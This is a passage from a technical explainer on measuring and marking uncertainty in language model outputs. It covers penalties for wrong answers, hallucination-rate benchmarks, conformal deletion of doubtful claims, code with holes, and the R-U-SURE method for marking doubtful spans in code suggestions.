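which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which does not match its formula.) Some school and university entrance exams use similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the target to be explicit so that a model can adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, the best model depends on what the penalty happens to be, unless one of the models is always right.

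The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis already measures how often models guess when they do not know the answer. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes AA-Omniscience, a private test of 3,000 factual questions that includes this measure, called the hallucination rate. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

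A model with a high hallucination rate can still give few wrong answers, because the rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right. A model that answered 90% of questions correctly and guessed wrong on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 6% of all questions.

The size of the penalty can change which of the two Gemini models looks better. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. The table shows the results per 100 questions, calculated from these figures and the hallucination rates.

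| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 37.4 | 53 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 49.9 | 46 | 29 |

Carbon scores higher than Argon when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, but lower when the penalty is more than about 4. The published scores of 54 and 46 are consistent with a penalty of 1. Either model might have answered differently if the instructions had stated a penalty of 9, so the last column compares only the answers they gave.

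The firm's overall index also discourages guessing somewhat. Accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate makes up 5%. For a model with Carbon's results, one more guess would raise the index only if it had more than a 58% chance of being right.

With a penalty of 1, these tests score answers and refusals as the rule for spans scores asserting and leaving out, but they allow only those two responses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too crude, since it ignores the size of an error and the degree of doubt. A test could also allow marked answers, worth $\alpha$ if right and $-\beta$ if wrong. Such penalties influence how developers train and choose models, whereas a program can mark spans in the output of any model it can sample from.

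### Deleting claims until a guarantee holds

Developers may prefer to limit errors directly instead of putting a price on them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, let the developer decide how often an answer may contain a false claim. Their program then deletes doubtful claims until the answers meet that target. It uses conformal prediction, the same technique that can produce a set of plausible review scores. With $\varepsilon$ for the permitted share of answers containing an error, the procedure is as follows:

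1. Collect $n$ questions and generate an answer to each.
2. Split every answer into separate claims and label each claim true or false.
3. Give each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how many other samples support it.
4. For each answer, find the safe cut-off. This is the lowest cut-off at which deleting every claim with a lower score leaves no false claims.
5. Sort the $n$ safe cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up.
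6. For a new question, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off and rewrite the rest as continuous text.

Suppose there are nine labelled answers with safe cut-offs of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85. If errors may remain in 20% of answers, the cut-off is the eighth value (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.60. In the sentence about the inspection, this cut-off keeps the depot, which scores 0.9, and deletes the date and the name.

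The new answer also has a safe cut-off, but its value is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, this cut-off is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest of the nine known values, in which case a cut-off of 0.60 removes every false claim.

The guarantee does not require the scores to be calibrated or even informative. It would hold if the program scored claims at random, but the program would then have to delete far more true claims to reach the target. The number of labelled answers also limits how strict the target can be. With nine labelled answers, the program can guarantee an error rate below 10% only by deleting every claim.

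Mohri and Hashimoto tested the procedure on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves. Their best scores came from drawing five more samples and counting how many supported each claim. The table gives approximate results. An answer counts as correct only if it contains no false or unverifiable claims.

| Task | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Claims deleted |
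|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google searches | 75% | 90% | A quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

With a strict target, most of the biographies became shorter but remained informative, although for one athlete the program deleted every claim and advised the reader to use a search engine. In one maths problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit $i$ and got one wrong. The program removed the faulty step and the final answer, which left a partial solution for the reader to complete.

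Deleting claims one by one can also break an argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### Programs with holes

Code breaks easily when a part is missing, so a model that leaves out doubtful code has to mark the gap. In *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023) replace the uncertain parts of a program with holes. The program then stands for every complete program that a user could make by filling in the holes, and the aim is for the right program to be among them.

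The holes have to cover whole units of code. For example, in `print([1,2,3])`, a hole can replace the contents of the list or the entire list, but not the contents and one bracket. Khakhar and colleagues start with the model's greedy output and compute versions with increasingly large holes. Each version removes as little code as possible while bringing the remaining code's improbability, the sum of its $-\log p$ values, below a given limit. They then test these versions on examples with known solutions and choose the smallest holes that miss the right program at most $k$ times.

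With $n$ examples, $k$ is the largest number for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i} < \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer misses if the true error rate were $\varepsilon$. With 100 examples, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula allows six misses, well below the 15 that an error rate of 15% would produce on average. This margin protects against an unlucky set of examples. It guarantees, with probability at least 99%, that the chosen setting will include the right program at least 85% of the time.

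The method had to remove much of the code to reach the 85% target. It was tested on PICARD, which turns questions into database queries, and an early version of OpenAI's Codex, which completed Python programs. The models' top suggestions were right about 70% and 74% of the time. The method removed about 45% of the code units from the queries and 55% from the Python programs. A simpler method that removed the least likely unit at each step took out about ten percentage points more in both cases.

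Part of this loss may come from the strict test, which counts a miss whenever the code outside the holes differs from the reference solution, even if both programs do the same thing. Better models would probably need smaller holes to meet the same target. Allowing several holes instead of one made little difference, which suggests that most errors were concentrated in one place.

A hole shows the programmer where work remains, but it discards the model's guess. If that guess has an even chance of being right and is quick to check, a marked span is more useful.

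### Guarantees and expected utility

A guarantee limits how often errors occur, whereas expected utility weighs each error against the value of the text. Suppose an answer contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. Under the rule for spans, the model asserts all ten, because each has an expected value of 0.9. But the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%, so a developer who wants 80% of answers to be free of errors has to delete some of them. The choice depends on whether one mistake spoils the whole answer, as it may in a contract, or is tolerable, as it often is in a list of restaurant tips.

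The conformal guarantee is also an average over questions. If half the questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones, the program could meet an 80% target by giving error-free answers to 95% of the first group and only 65% of the second. A user who asks only about obscure people would get much lower reliability than the 80% target. Mohri and Hashimoto point out this limitation and add that the guarantee can fail if the kinds of questions change over time.

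Their guarantee also averages over the labelled answers the developer might have collected. When they repeatedly set the cut-off on half of the 50 questions and tested it on the other half, the share of correct answers matched the target on average but varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of this variation probably comes from having only 25 questions in each test. Khakhar and colleagues' $\delta$ accounts for the risk of an unlucky calibration set, but their guarantee still averages over requests.

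Expected utility needs no labelled answers, but it depends on the model's probabilities and on the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the samples agree on a date nine times in ten but are right only six times in ten, the program will assert dates that it should mark, and the calculation will not show the mistake. Labelled answers would show it, because false claims with high scores raise the safe cut-off.

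The two approaches can work together. Daheim and Gurevych use conformal prediction to narrow the set of plausible tutoring strategies or review scores, then choose the output with the highest expected utility over that set. The conformal guarantee covers the set, but not the quality of the tutor's reply or the review.

A program could similarly combine a cut-off with expected values for spans. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee concerns only the claims above the cut-off, so it would still hold for the unmarked text if the program marked the other claims instead of deleting them. In the inspection example, the cut-off of 0.60 would leave the depot unmarked, and the program would use expected values to choose between marking and deleting the rest. It would mark the date, which is worth 0.2 with a mark, and delete the name, which would be worth −0.1 with a mark.

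## Choosing which spans to mark across a whole output

The rule for a single span uses the probability that the span is right. That was easy to estimate for the inspection because each of the ten samples either contained "14 May" or did not. Longer texts, especially programs, rarely line up as easily. One sample may have an extra line that shifts everything below it, and another may take the same steps in a different order. Counting agreement therefore requires first matching the parts of one text to the parts of another, and the best matching can depend on which parts are marked.

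R-U-SURE (Randomized Utility-driven Synthesis of Uncertain Regions) chooses the correspondence and the marks together. Johnson and colleagues developed the method at Google for code suggestions, and it works with any model that can supply samples, without retraining.

### Samples as possible intentions

Suppose a programmer has written half a file and a model suggests the rest. The programmer's intended version is unknown, so R-U-SURE treats each sample from the model as a version the programmer might want. It uses one sample as the prototype, whose text the programmer will see, and searches for the best set of tokens to mark in it.

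With $g_1, \dots, g_K$ for the samples, $g_1$ for the prototype and $A$ for the set of all its marked versions, the program looks for

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in A} \frac{u(s, g_1) + \dots + u(s, g_K)}{K}$$

Here $u(s, g)$ is the utility of the marked suggestion $s$ to someone who wants $g$. This is the MBR rule, except that the candidates are all the marked versions of one text, rather than several different texts.

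The prototype is one of the $K$ samples, so it agrees with itself on every token. Comparing each output with itself usually doesn't affect which output is selected, but here it makes tokens slightly less likely to be marked. The effect was small in the experiments, which used 31 samples. A token that appears in 20 of the other 30 samples has a share of 0.68 instead of 0.67.

Johnson and colleagues used the most probable of the 31 samples as the prototype. A developer could instead pick the prototype by MBR selection, since the search for marks works with any sample. The search cannot improve the prototype's text, so the best it can do with a poor prototype is mark much of it.

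### Utility as the cost of editing

The utility function imagines the programmer editing the suggestion into the version they want. It scores each edit as follows.

| Edit | Unmarked token | Marked token |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a token of the suggestion | 1 | $\alpha$ |
| Delete a token of the suggestion | −1 | $-\beta$ |
| Insert a token the suggestion lacks | 0 | 0 |

The scores for keeping and deleting are the same as in the single-span rule. Insertions have no penalty because the programmer would have to type those tokens anyway, so an empty suggestion has a utility of 0.

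There are usually many ways to edit one text into another, and the utility is the score of the best one. Trying them all would take too long, so the program uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building up from smaller ones. Let $T_{i,j}$ be the best score for turning the first $j$ tokens of the suggestion into the first $i$ tokens of the wanted text. The last edit must be one of the three in the table, so

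$$T_{i,j} = \max \begin{cases} T_{i-1,\,j-1} + r_j & \text{if the two tokens match (keep)} \\ T_{i-1,\,j} & \text{(insert)} \\ T_{i,\,j-1} - d_j & \text{(delete)} \end{cases}$$

where $r_j$ and $d_j$ are 1 for an unmarked token, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a marked one.

Suppose the suggestion is "a b c" with only c marked, and the programmer wants "a c b d". With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the program fills in this table from the top left.

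| Wanted so far | Nothing | a | a b | a b c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2.3 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| a c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| a c b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| a c b d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |

The bottom-right cell gives the utility, 1.7. The programmer keeps a, inserts a c, keeps b, deletes the marked c and inserts d, for a score of 1 + 1 − 0.3. They could instead keep the c and delete the b, but deleting the unmarked b subtracts 1, so the score would be only 1 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.7.

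### A case where counting by position marks too much

Suppose the program has two samples, the prototype "a b c" and the text "a c b d". The table gives the utility of each way of marking b and c.

| Marked tokens | If "a b c" is wanted | If "a c b d" is wanted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| b | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| c | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| b and c | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

(Marking a as well would lower every average by 0.3, because both texts begin with it.)

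A program that compared the samples position by position would find different tokens in the second and third places. It would calculate an agreement of 0.5 for each, which is within the 0.3 to 0.7 range for marking, and mark both. The average utility would be 1.9, which is worse than marking nothing. Marking one token is enough, because the two have only swapped places and at least one can stay whichever text the programmer wants.

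One could also align the texts first, as programmers' "diff" tools do, and then count how often each token stays the same. Gros and Devanbu (2025) use a similar comparison in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, assigning higher confidence to the parts of a program that stay the same across more samples. They describe R-U-SURE's search as a "clever optimization algorithm" that is more complex than theirs.

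Aligning the texts with a diff first would work in this example, because the diff would keep either b or c and only the other would look doubtful. But a diff fixes which tokens correspond before the program has chosen any marks. If a third sample also swapped b and c, the diff might keep b in one swapped sample and c in the other. Each token would then be kept in two of the three samples, a share of 0.67, and the program would mark both. Marking both has an average utility of 1.73, compared with 2.03 for marking c alone.

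### Why the program cannot try every combination

A prototype with $N$ tokens can be marked in $2^N$ ways. Three tokens give 8 ways, and 100 tokens give about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that scored a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to score them all.

The value of marking one token depends on which others are marked, so deciding about each token separately would be fast but unreliable. For example, if "a c b d" is the wanted output, marking b raises the utility from 1.0 to 1.7 when c is unmarked but lowers it from 1.7 to 1.4 when c is already marked.

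### One decision diagram per sample

The search is manageable for a single sample. The program builds a decision diagram, a network of points joined by arrows, from the same table it uses to calculate the utility. Each cell becomes a point, and each possible edit becomes an arrow labeled with its score. An edit that keeps or deletes a prototype token gets two arrows, one for when the token is marked and one for when it is not.

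Every route through the diagram covers each prototype token exactly once, so it represents one way of editing the text together with one set of marks. The route with the highest total gives the best marks for that sample. In the small example, the diagram for "a c b d" has 20 points and 52 arrows. The diagram for two texts of 100 tokens has about 10,000 points, which a computer can search quickly.

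Different samples have different best marks, but the programmer will see only one version. For example, marking nothing is best for "a b c", while marking either b or c is best for "a c b d". A single diagram covering all the samples would need a point for every combination of positions in them, which is more than $10^{60}$ points for 31 samples of 100 tokens.

### Prices that bring the samples into agreement

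R-U-SURE keeps the diagrams separate and adjusts their scores until the same marks are best in all of them, a technique called dual decomposition. *A Tutorial on Dual Decomposition and Lagrangian Relaxation for Inference* (Rush and Collins, 2014) describes its use for language problems such as combining a grammar with a part-of-speech tagger, where each is easy to solve alone but the two solutions have to match.

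The adjustments work like prices. For each token, the program adds an amount to the score for marking it in one diagram and takes the same amount away in others, so that the prices for a token always add up to zero. Let $b_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is marked and 0 if not, let $w^{(k)}(b)$ be the utility of the marks $b$ for sample $k$, and let $\lambda^{(k)}$ be the list of prices for that sample. The program solves each diagram separately and adds up the results:

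$$L(\lambda) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{b^{(k)}} \left[ w^{(k)}(b^{(k)}) + \lambda^{(k)} \cdot b^{(k)} \right], \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda^{(k)} = 0$$

$L$ is an upper bound on the best total utility for any set of Lagrange multipliers. If every diagram used the same marks, the multiplier terms would cancel and leave the true total for those marks. Allowing each diagram its own marks can only raise the maximum. The program minimizes $L$ over the multipliers to make the bound as tight as possible.

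In the example, an adjustment of 0.3 for each of b and c is enough. The program adds it for "a b c" and subtracts it for "a c b d".

| Marked tokens | "a b c" with prices | "a c b d" with prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| b | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| c | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| b and c | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The highest scores are 3.0 and 1.4, so the bound on the average utility is 4.4 / 2 = 2.2. Marking only c is among the best choices in both columns, and its true average utility is also 2.2. This proves that no other set of marks can do better, without the program having to try them all. Rush and Collins call such a proof a certificate of optimality.

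### How the program finds the prices

The program starts with all prices at zero and updates one token at a time:

1. For each sample, find the best score with the token marked and the best score with it unmarked, and subtract the second from the first.
2. Average these differences over the samples.
3. Change each sample's price for the token so that its difference equals the average.

Written with $\delta_i^{(k)}$ for the difference in sample $k$, the update is

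$$\lambda_i^{(k)} \leftarrow \lambda_i^{(k)} - \delta_i^{(k)} + \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k'} \delta_i^{(k')}$$

With all multipliers at zero, the best scores are 3.0 and 1.7, so the bound on the average is 2.35. For token b, the difference is −0.3 for "a b c" and 0 for "a c b d", where marking c instead scores the same. The average is −0.15, so b's multipliers become 0.15 and −0.15. For token c, the differences are now −0.3 and 0.15, so its multipliers become 0.225 and −0.225. This lowers the bound to 2.275. Updating b again lowers it to about 2.24, and as the program keeps alternating between the two tokens, each update halves the remaining distance to 2.2.

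The update comes from Lange and Swoboda's *Efficient Message Passing for 0-1 ILPs with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2020), which applied it to problems such as tracking cells in microscope images. Lange and Swoboda proved that an update never makes the bound worse and that no other change to the same item's Lagrange multipliers would improve the bound more. In their diagrams, each set of choices corresponds to at most one route. Johnson and colleagues had to extend the diagrams for R-U-SURE because the same marks can go with many different ways of editing the text. The program takes the best of these routes.

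The program can find the differences without a new search for every token because it stores the best score from the start of the diagram to each point and from each point to the end. Combining the two gives the score of the best route through any arrow. Adjusting the scores at one token affects only the routes before or after that token, so most of the stored scores remain valid when the program moves to the next one. The program sweeps forwards through the prototype, then backwards, and repeats until the bound stops falling.

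### When the bound is out of reach

Sometimes no per-token score adjustments can make the diagrams agree. Suppose one sample gains a point if b and c are both marked or both unmarked, and another gains a point if exactly one of them is marked. Any set of marks earns a total of one point, but the bound never falls below two, because each adjustment applies to a single token while the diagrams disagree about the combination. The updates can also stop improving the bound before it reaches its lowest possible value.

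In these cases the program chooses greedily, one token at a time. It gives each token the more promising value, then adjusts the scores of the remaining tokens to account for that choice. It needs a similar step to break ties. In the small example, marking b and marking c are equally good, but once b is marked, it is best to leave c unmarked.

Johnson and colleagues found that the gap between the bound and the utility of the chosen marks was zero, to within rounding error, more than 85% of the time. The gap was practically zero in about 90% to 98% of cases when the program marked spans, depending on how the examples had been cut from their source files, and in all cases when it only chose where a suggestion should end. Any remaining gap is the most utility that better marks could add. For example, if the bound is 2.3 and the chosen marks have an average utility of 2.2, better marks could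 add at most 0.1.

A matching bound proves only that the marks are the best for these samples and this utility function. The bound would be just as likely to match if all 31 samples contained the same bug.

### Adapting the method to real code

Plain edit distance treats code as a string of tokens and ignores its structure. It might keep a comma from one function call by matching it with a comma in another, which no programmer would do. Johnson and colleagues therefore changed the utility function in several ways for their experiments.

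The first change makes edits follow the structure of the code. A simple parser groups the tokens by matching brackets, so that `send(user, date)` contains a group for the part in parentheses. The program can delete or insert a whole group, or match it with another group at the same depth and then compare their contents. Samples often break off mid-statement, so the parser has to tolerate errors, which it does by supplying missing closing brackets and treating stray ones as ordinary tokens. For Python, where indentation shows which lines belong together, the parser treats indents as another kind of bracket. It also splits text in quotation marks into smaller pieces, so the program can mark a few words of a function's description.

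Another change limits where marks can start and end. A mark covering a single parenthesis would be useless, so a mark that starts inside a group must end inside the same group. The program enforces this with an extra decision diagram that depends only on the prototype. Permitted marks score zero in this diagram, and forbidden ones score minus infinity. Because the diagrams are separate, the limits can be changed without modifying the utility function.

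Johnson and colleagues also added a penalty for each place where the programmer has to start editing, since finding the place can be harder than making the change. They counted utility per character, with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.3$. Starting an edit lowers utility by 5 in unmarked text, as much as deleting five wrong characters, but by only 0.25 in marked text. Each new mark lowers utility by 0.75, so the program tends to use one longer mark instead of several short ones close together.

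The charge also lets the program flag missing code. In the small example, the absence of d carries no penalty, so marking it would gain nothing. With the charge, an unmarked gap where the programmer has to add something carries a penalty of 5, and an empty mark there avoids most of that penalty. If $q$ is the chance that something is missing, an empty mark is worthwhile when $0.75 + 0.25q < 5q$, or when $q$ is above about 16%. Johnson and colleagues give the threshold as 30%, which would fit a charge of 0.75 at both ends of the mark.

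The last change lets the program end the suggestion early at certain points, after which the remaining tokens bring neither gains nor losses. This suits editors that show a suggestion in grey as the programmer types, where a long wrong suggestion is a nuisance. In the small example, stopping after b has an average utility of 2.0, the same as showing all three tokens unmarked. Showing c with a mark is better, at 2.2. A developer can allow marks, stopping or both.

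The same method can instead select the parts of an output that are likely to be useful. In one experiment, the program selected the function calls in a sample that the programmer was likely to need, so that an editor could show their documentation in advance. A correct selection scored 0.7, a wrong one scored −0.3, and an unselected call scored zero, so selecting a call was worthwhile if it had more than a 30% chance of being needed. Names that had not yet appeared in the file counted ten times as much as those that had, because the programmer was less likely to know them.

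### Running time

Each sweep takes time proportional to the number of samples and to the square of their length. Johnson and colleagues measured the following times on an ordinary cloud server without a graphics processor.

| Samples | Parsing and building diagrams | Finding the marks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 samples of 8 lines | 1 to 1.5 seconds | 0.02 to 0.06 seconds |
| 32 samples of 8 lines | 3 to 5 seconds | 0.1 to 1.5 seconds |
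| 32 samples of about 23 lines | 8 to 40 seconds | 0.5 to 6 seconds |

The total ranges from about a second to most of a minute, plus the time to draw the samples. This is too slow for suggestions that appear as someone types, but it may be acceptable for a longer piece of code that the programmer will review anyway.

Building the diagrams takes most of the time, because Johnson and colleagues designed that part of the code to be flexible rather than fast. They expect a version written for one task, in a faster programming language or for a graphics processor, to take much less time. The search for marks can also stop early and return the best ones found so far.

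### Training a model to leave gaps itself

Another way to save time is distillation, which means running the slow method on many examples in advance and training a model to imitate its marks. Johnson and colleagues report that a model trained this way worked in real time with comparable accuracy, but they give no figures.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues at Tencent (2026) use a related idea in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, though their method is not modeled on R-U-SURE. They train code models to write a placeholder wherever a guess would probably be wrong, so the model needs to produce only one output. The programmer then tabs through the placeholders and fills them in.

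Their rule compares two costs. Correcting a wrong guess costs $C_{\text{wrong}}$, filling in a placeholder costs $C_{\text{fill}}$, and a correct guess costs nothing. If $p$ is the probability of the model's best guess, a placeholder is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{wrong}} > C_{\text{fill}}$, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{fill}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If filling in a placeholder takes three seconds and correcting a wrong token takes ten, the model should leave a placeholder whenever the probability $p$ that its token is correct is below 0.7. This is the reject option applied to single tokens.

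Zhu and colleagues applied a fixed cut-off to the token probabilities of untrained models, but no setting they tried brought a net saving. They therefore trained the models on records of what programmers had done with earlier suggestions. In 10,000 of the training examples, they put placeholders where the programmer had changed tokens. In another 5,000, the suggestion had been right, so they left it unchanged. They then used reinforcement learning to reward outputs that would need little editing.

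They tested the models on 523 cases in which human annotators agreed that a placeholder was needed. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on records with placeholders reduced the difference between its output and the programmer's final code from 60.8% to 36.4%. A model trained on the same kind of records without placeholders reached 39.3%. Most of the improvement on this measure therefore came from learning what programmers write, and placeholders added about three percentage points.

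The measure may undervalue placeholders because it counts changed characters, not the time spent looking for mistakes. In a live comparison covering 1.8 million suggestions, programmers spent an average of 2.3 seconds reading and editing when the model could leave placeholders, and 3.3 seconds when it could not.

A trained model is limited to the costs and the kind of gap it learned, whereas with R-U-SURE a developer can change $\alpha$, $\beta$ or the limits on marks and run the search again on the same samples.

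### Utilities the search cannot handle

Ordinary MBR selection has a few dozen candidates, so a program can score each one with any utility function, including a judge model. R-U-SURE has to search far too many candidates to score individually. This search is possible only because the utility is a sum of small scores for separate edits, which can be placed on the arrows of a diagram. A judge model gives one score to a whole text, and that score cannot be divided among the arrows.

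Johnson and colleagues note that a utility based on behavioural equivalence, meaning whether two programs do the same thing, may be difficult to approximate. The expressions `x * 2` and `x + x` give the same result for any number, but an edit-distance utility counts two of their three tokens as different. If the samples are split between them, the method may mark code that is correct in every version. Renamed variables cause a similar problem. If the prototype has `total` where half the samples have `amount`, each use of the name counts as a separate disagreement, although the name doesn't affect the result.

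The limitation matters more for prose, where the same fact can be worded in many ways. "The inspection is on 14 May" and "They will inspect the depot on 14 May" give the same date in different words. A search based on edit distance could mark the differing words as doubtful, even though the reader has nothing to check. To avoid this, a program would first have to convert each text to a form that represents the same claim in the same way, such as a list of facts.

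Johnson and colleagues believe the edit-distance approach could also support several levels of confidence, or show alternatives next to a doubtful span. Each extension would add arrows to the diagrams without changing how the search works.

Some problems do not require the search. Daheim and Gurevych, who cite R-U-SURE as an inspiration for their work on tutoring and reviews, consider only a few strategies or scores and choose from a limited number of complete texts. Their program can therefore calculate every expected utility directly, using whatever utility function suits the task.

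## How accurately marked spans locate errors

The best marks for a set of samples can still miss the real mistakes. Measuring how often this happens requires outputs whose errors are known. Johnson and colleagues truncated existing code files, had a model continue them, and compared R-U-SURE's marks with the changes needed to turn each continuation into the original code.

### R-U-SURE's marks on code

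The model had 5 billion parameters and was trained on open-source code. The test set had 5,000 files in each of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python). Johnson and colleagues cut every file at a random point and set two tasks, continuing to the end of the file and continuing only to the end of the current block or statement. For Python, they added a third task, writing the description at the start of a function. This gave 45,000 examples, with 31 samples for each.

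The table compares R-U-SURE with two simpler methods. One marks every token whose generation probability is below a threshold. The other does the same with the prefix probability, the product of the generation probabilities up to and including that token. Sensitivity is the share of the code needing edits that a method marked. Specificity is the share of the code needing no edits that it left unmarked. Utility is the average gain over marking nothing, using the edit scores described earlier.

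| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Combined score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as much as possible | 90.8% | 6.9% | 12.7 | 81.8 |
| Token probability below 0.5 | 55.6% | 72.7% | 63.0 | 50.8 |
| Token probability below 0.7 | 63.8% | 65.0% | 64.4 | 58.4 |
| Token probability below 0.9 | 73.2% | 52.9% | 61.4 | 67.0 |
| Prefix probability below 0.5 | 89.3% | 27.4% | 41.9 | 83.3 |
| R-U-SURE | 85.8% | 62.2% | 72.1 | 84.4 |

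At similar specificity, R-U-SURE marked 86% of the code that needed editing, while the token-probability method with a threshold of 0.7 marked 64%. When Johnson and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to make R-U-SURE mark more or less code, it balanced sensitivity and specificity better than the simpler methods throughout.

The paper's combined score, labeled "F1", is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, which gives 2 × 85.8 × 62.2 / (85.8 + 62.2) = 72.1. F1 normally means the harmonic mean of recall, which is another name for sensitivity, and precision, which is the share of marked code that needs editing. The paper does not report precision.

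Precision depends on how much of the code is wrong. In a related test, the full suggestions contained an average of 139 wrong characters and 55 right ones, so about 72% of the text was wrong. If the same proportion applied here, about 85% of the code that R-U-SURE marked would have needed editing. With a better model that got 20% of its code wrong, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 36%, so most of the marked code would be correct.

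This test counts every difference from the original file as wrong, even code that would have worked equally well.

### Why marking almost everything scores so well

Marking as much as the syntax rules allowed gave a utility of 81.8, close to R-U-SURE's 84.4, although it left only 6.9% of the sound code unmarked. The reason lies in the scores and in the quality of the suggestions. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.3$, marking a wrong character raises the utility by 0.7, and marking a right one lowers it by 0.3. If 72% of the characters are wrong, marking all of them gains an average of 0.72 × 0.7 − 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.42 per character. If only 20% are wrong, it loses 0.10 per character. (These figures leave out the charges for starting an edit or a mark.)

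R-U-SURE's main advantage was that it left much more of the sound code unmarked, but these suggestions contained little sound code. A high utility is therefore weak evidence that the marks locate the errors. Utility is also summed over characters, so a mark counts the same whether it is the only one or one of hundreds. A programmer who sees nine tenths of a suggestion marked learns that the suggestion is unreliable, but not where to look. Sensitivity and specificity together are better evidence for R-U-SURE than its utility.

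The utility was also lower on real files than on the model's samples. R-U-SURE's marked suggestions scored 113.8 against the 31 samples used in the search, 109.1 against one further sample, and 84.4 against the real file. The first drop means that the search slightly overfitted its samples. The larger second drop means that the model's samples were more like each other than like the code people had written, so agreement among them overstated how much of a suggestion a user would keep.

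### Suggestion length and function calls

When R-U-SURE could only choose where to end a suggestion, it kept an average of 38.8 right characters and 31.8 wrong ones. Stopping before the first token with a probability below 0.01 kept about as many right characters (38.9) but 52.3 wrong ones. R-U-SURE's average utility was 7.0, compared with 1.0 for the best simpler rule. Letting it mark spans as well raised the utility to 12.3 and reduced the wrong characters left unmarked to 22.3.

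In the experiment on function calls, R-U-SURE selected an average of 3.6 correct tokens and 2.1 incorrect ones. Selecting every call in the sample, without its arguments, gave 3.0 correct and 4.6 incorrect. R-U-SURE could select more correct tokens because it included the arguments when the samples agreed on them. Including the arguments for every call raised the number of incorrect tokens to 9.6.

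### Why generation probabilities miss errors

A token's generation probability is conditioned on the text before it, even if that text is wrong. In one of Johnson and colleagues' examples, a program must convert a binary number to decimal. The model wrote `binary /= 10`, which leaves a fraction, whereas the correct program divides and rounds down. The token `/=` had a low probability, but once it was there, `10` was very likely because almost nothing else would make sense.

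Suppose the probabilities were 0.2 for `/=` and 0.98 for `10`. A program that marks tokens below 0.7 would mark the operator and present the number as certain, although both belong to the same doubtful step. Similarly, if a model writing prose names the wrong town, the rest of the town's name and its county may still have high probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities together solves this problem. The prefix probability of `10` is 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196, so the program marks it. But the product can never rise, so the program also marks everything after `10`. This is why the prefix method had a sensitivity of 89% but a specificity of only 27%.

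Using samples avoids both problems. Samples that take a different step at this point lack the whole expression, so both the operator and the number look doubtful. If these samples then return to the same final line, they still support it. In the binary example, R-U-SURE marked every incorrect part. In a second example, it marked most of the incorrect parts, but some necessary changes fell outside the marks.

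### Testing against the smallest repair

To avoid counting harmless differences as errors, Gros and Devanbu looked for the smallest change that would make a faulty program work. They used 1,775 programming problems with hidden tests and two models, GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. They labelled the code as follows:

1. Have the model write a program for each problem, and run the tests.
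2. If the program passes, label every line correct.
3. If it fails, show the failed tests to two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, and ask for a repair that changes as little as possible.
4. Keep the smallest repair that passes all the tests. If there is none, use the differences from a known correct solution, where one exists.
5. Label a line wrong if the repair changes anything in it.

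GPT-4o solved 46% of the problems and Qwen 34%. Gros and Devanbu found repairs for 61% of the failed programs and dropped the rest, so the results leave out many of the worst failures. The stronger models' repairs to GPT-4o's programs changed an average of 39% of the tokens. Where only a reference solution was available, 65% of the tokens differed from it, though these problems were probably also harder. Nobody can prove that a repair is the smallest possible, so the labels are approximate.

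They compared four sources of confidence:

- **Token probability.** The confidence in a line is the lowest generation probability in it.
- **Multiple samples.** A diff shows what share of five further samples keep each token. The confidence in a line is the average of these shares.
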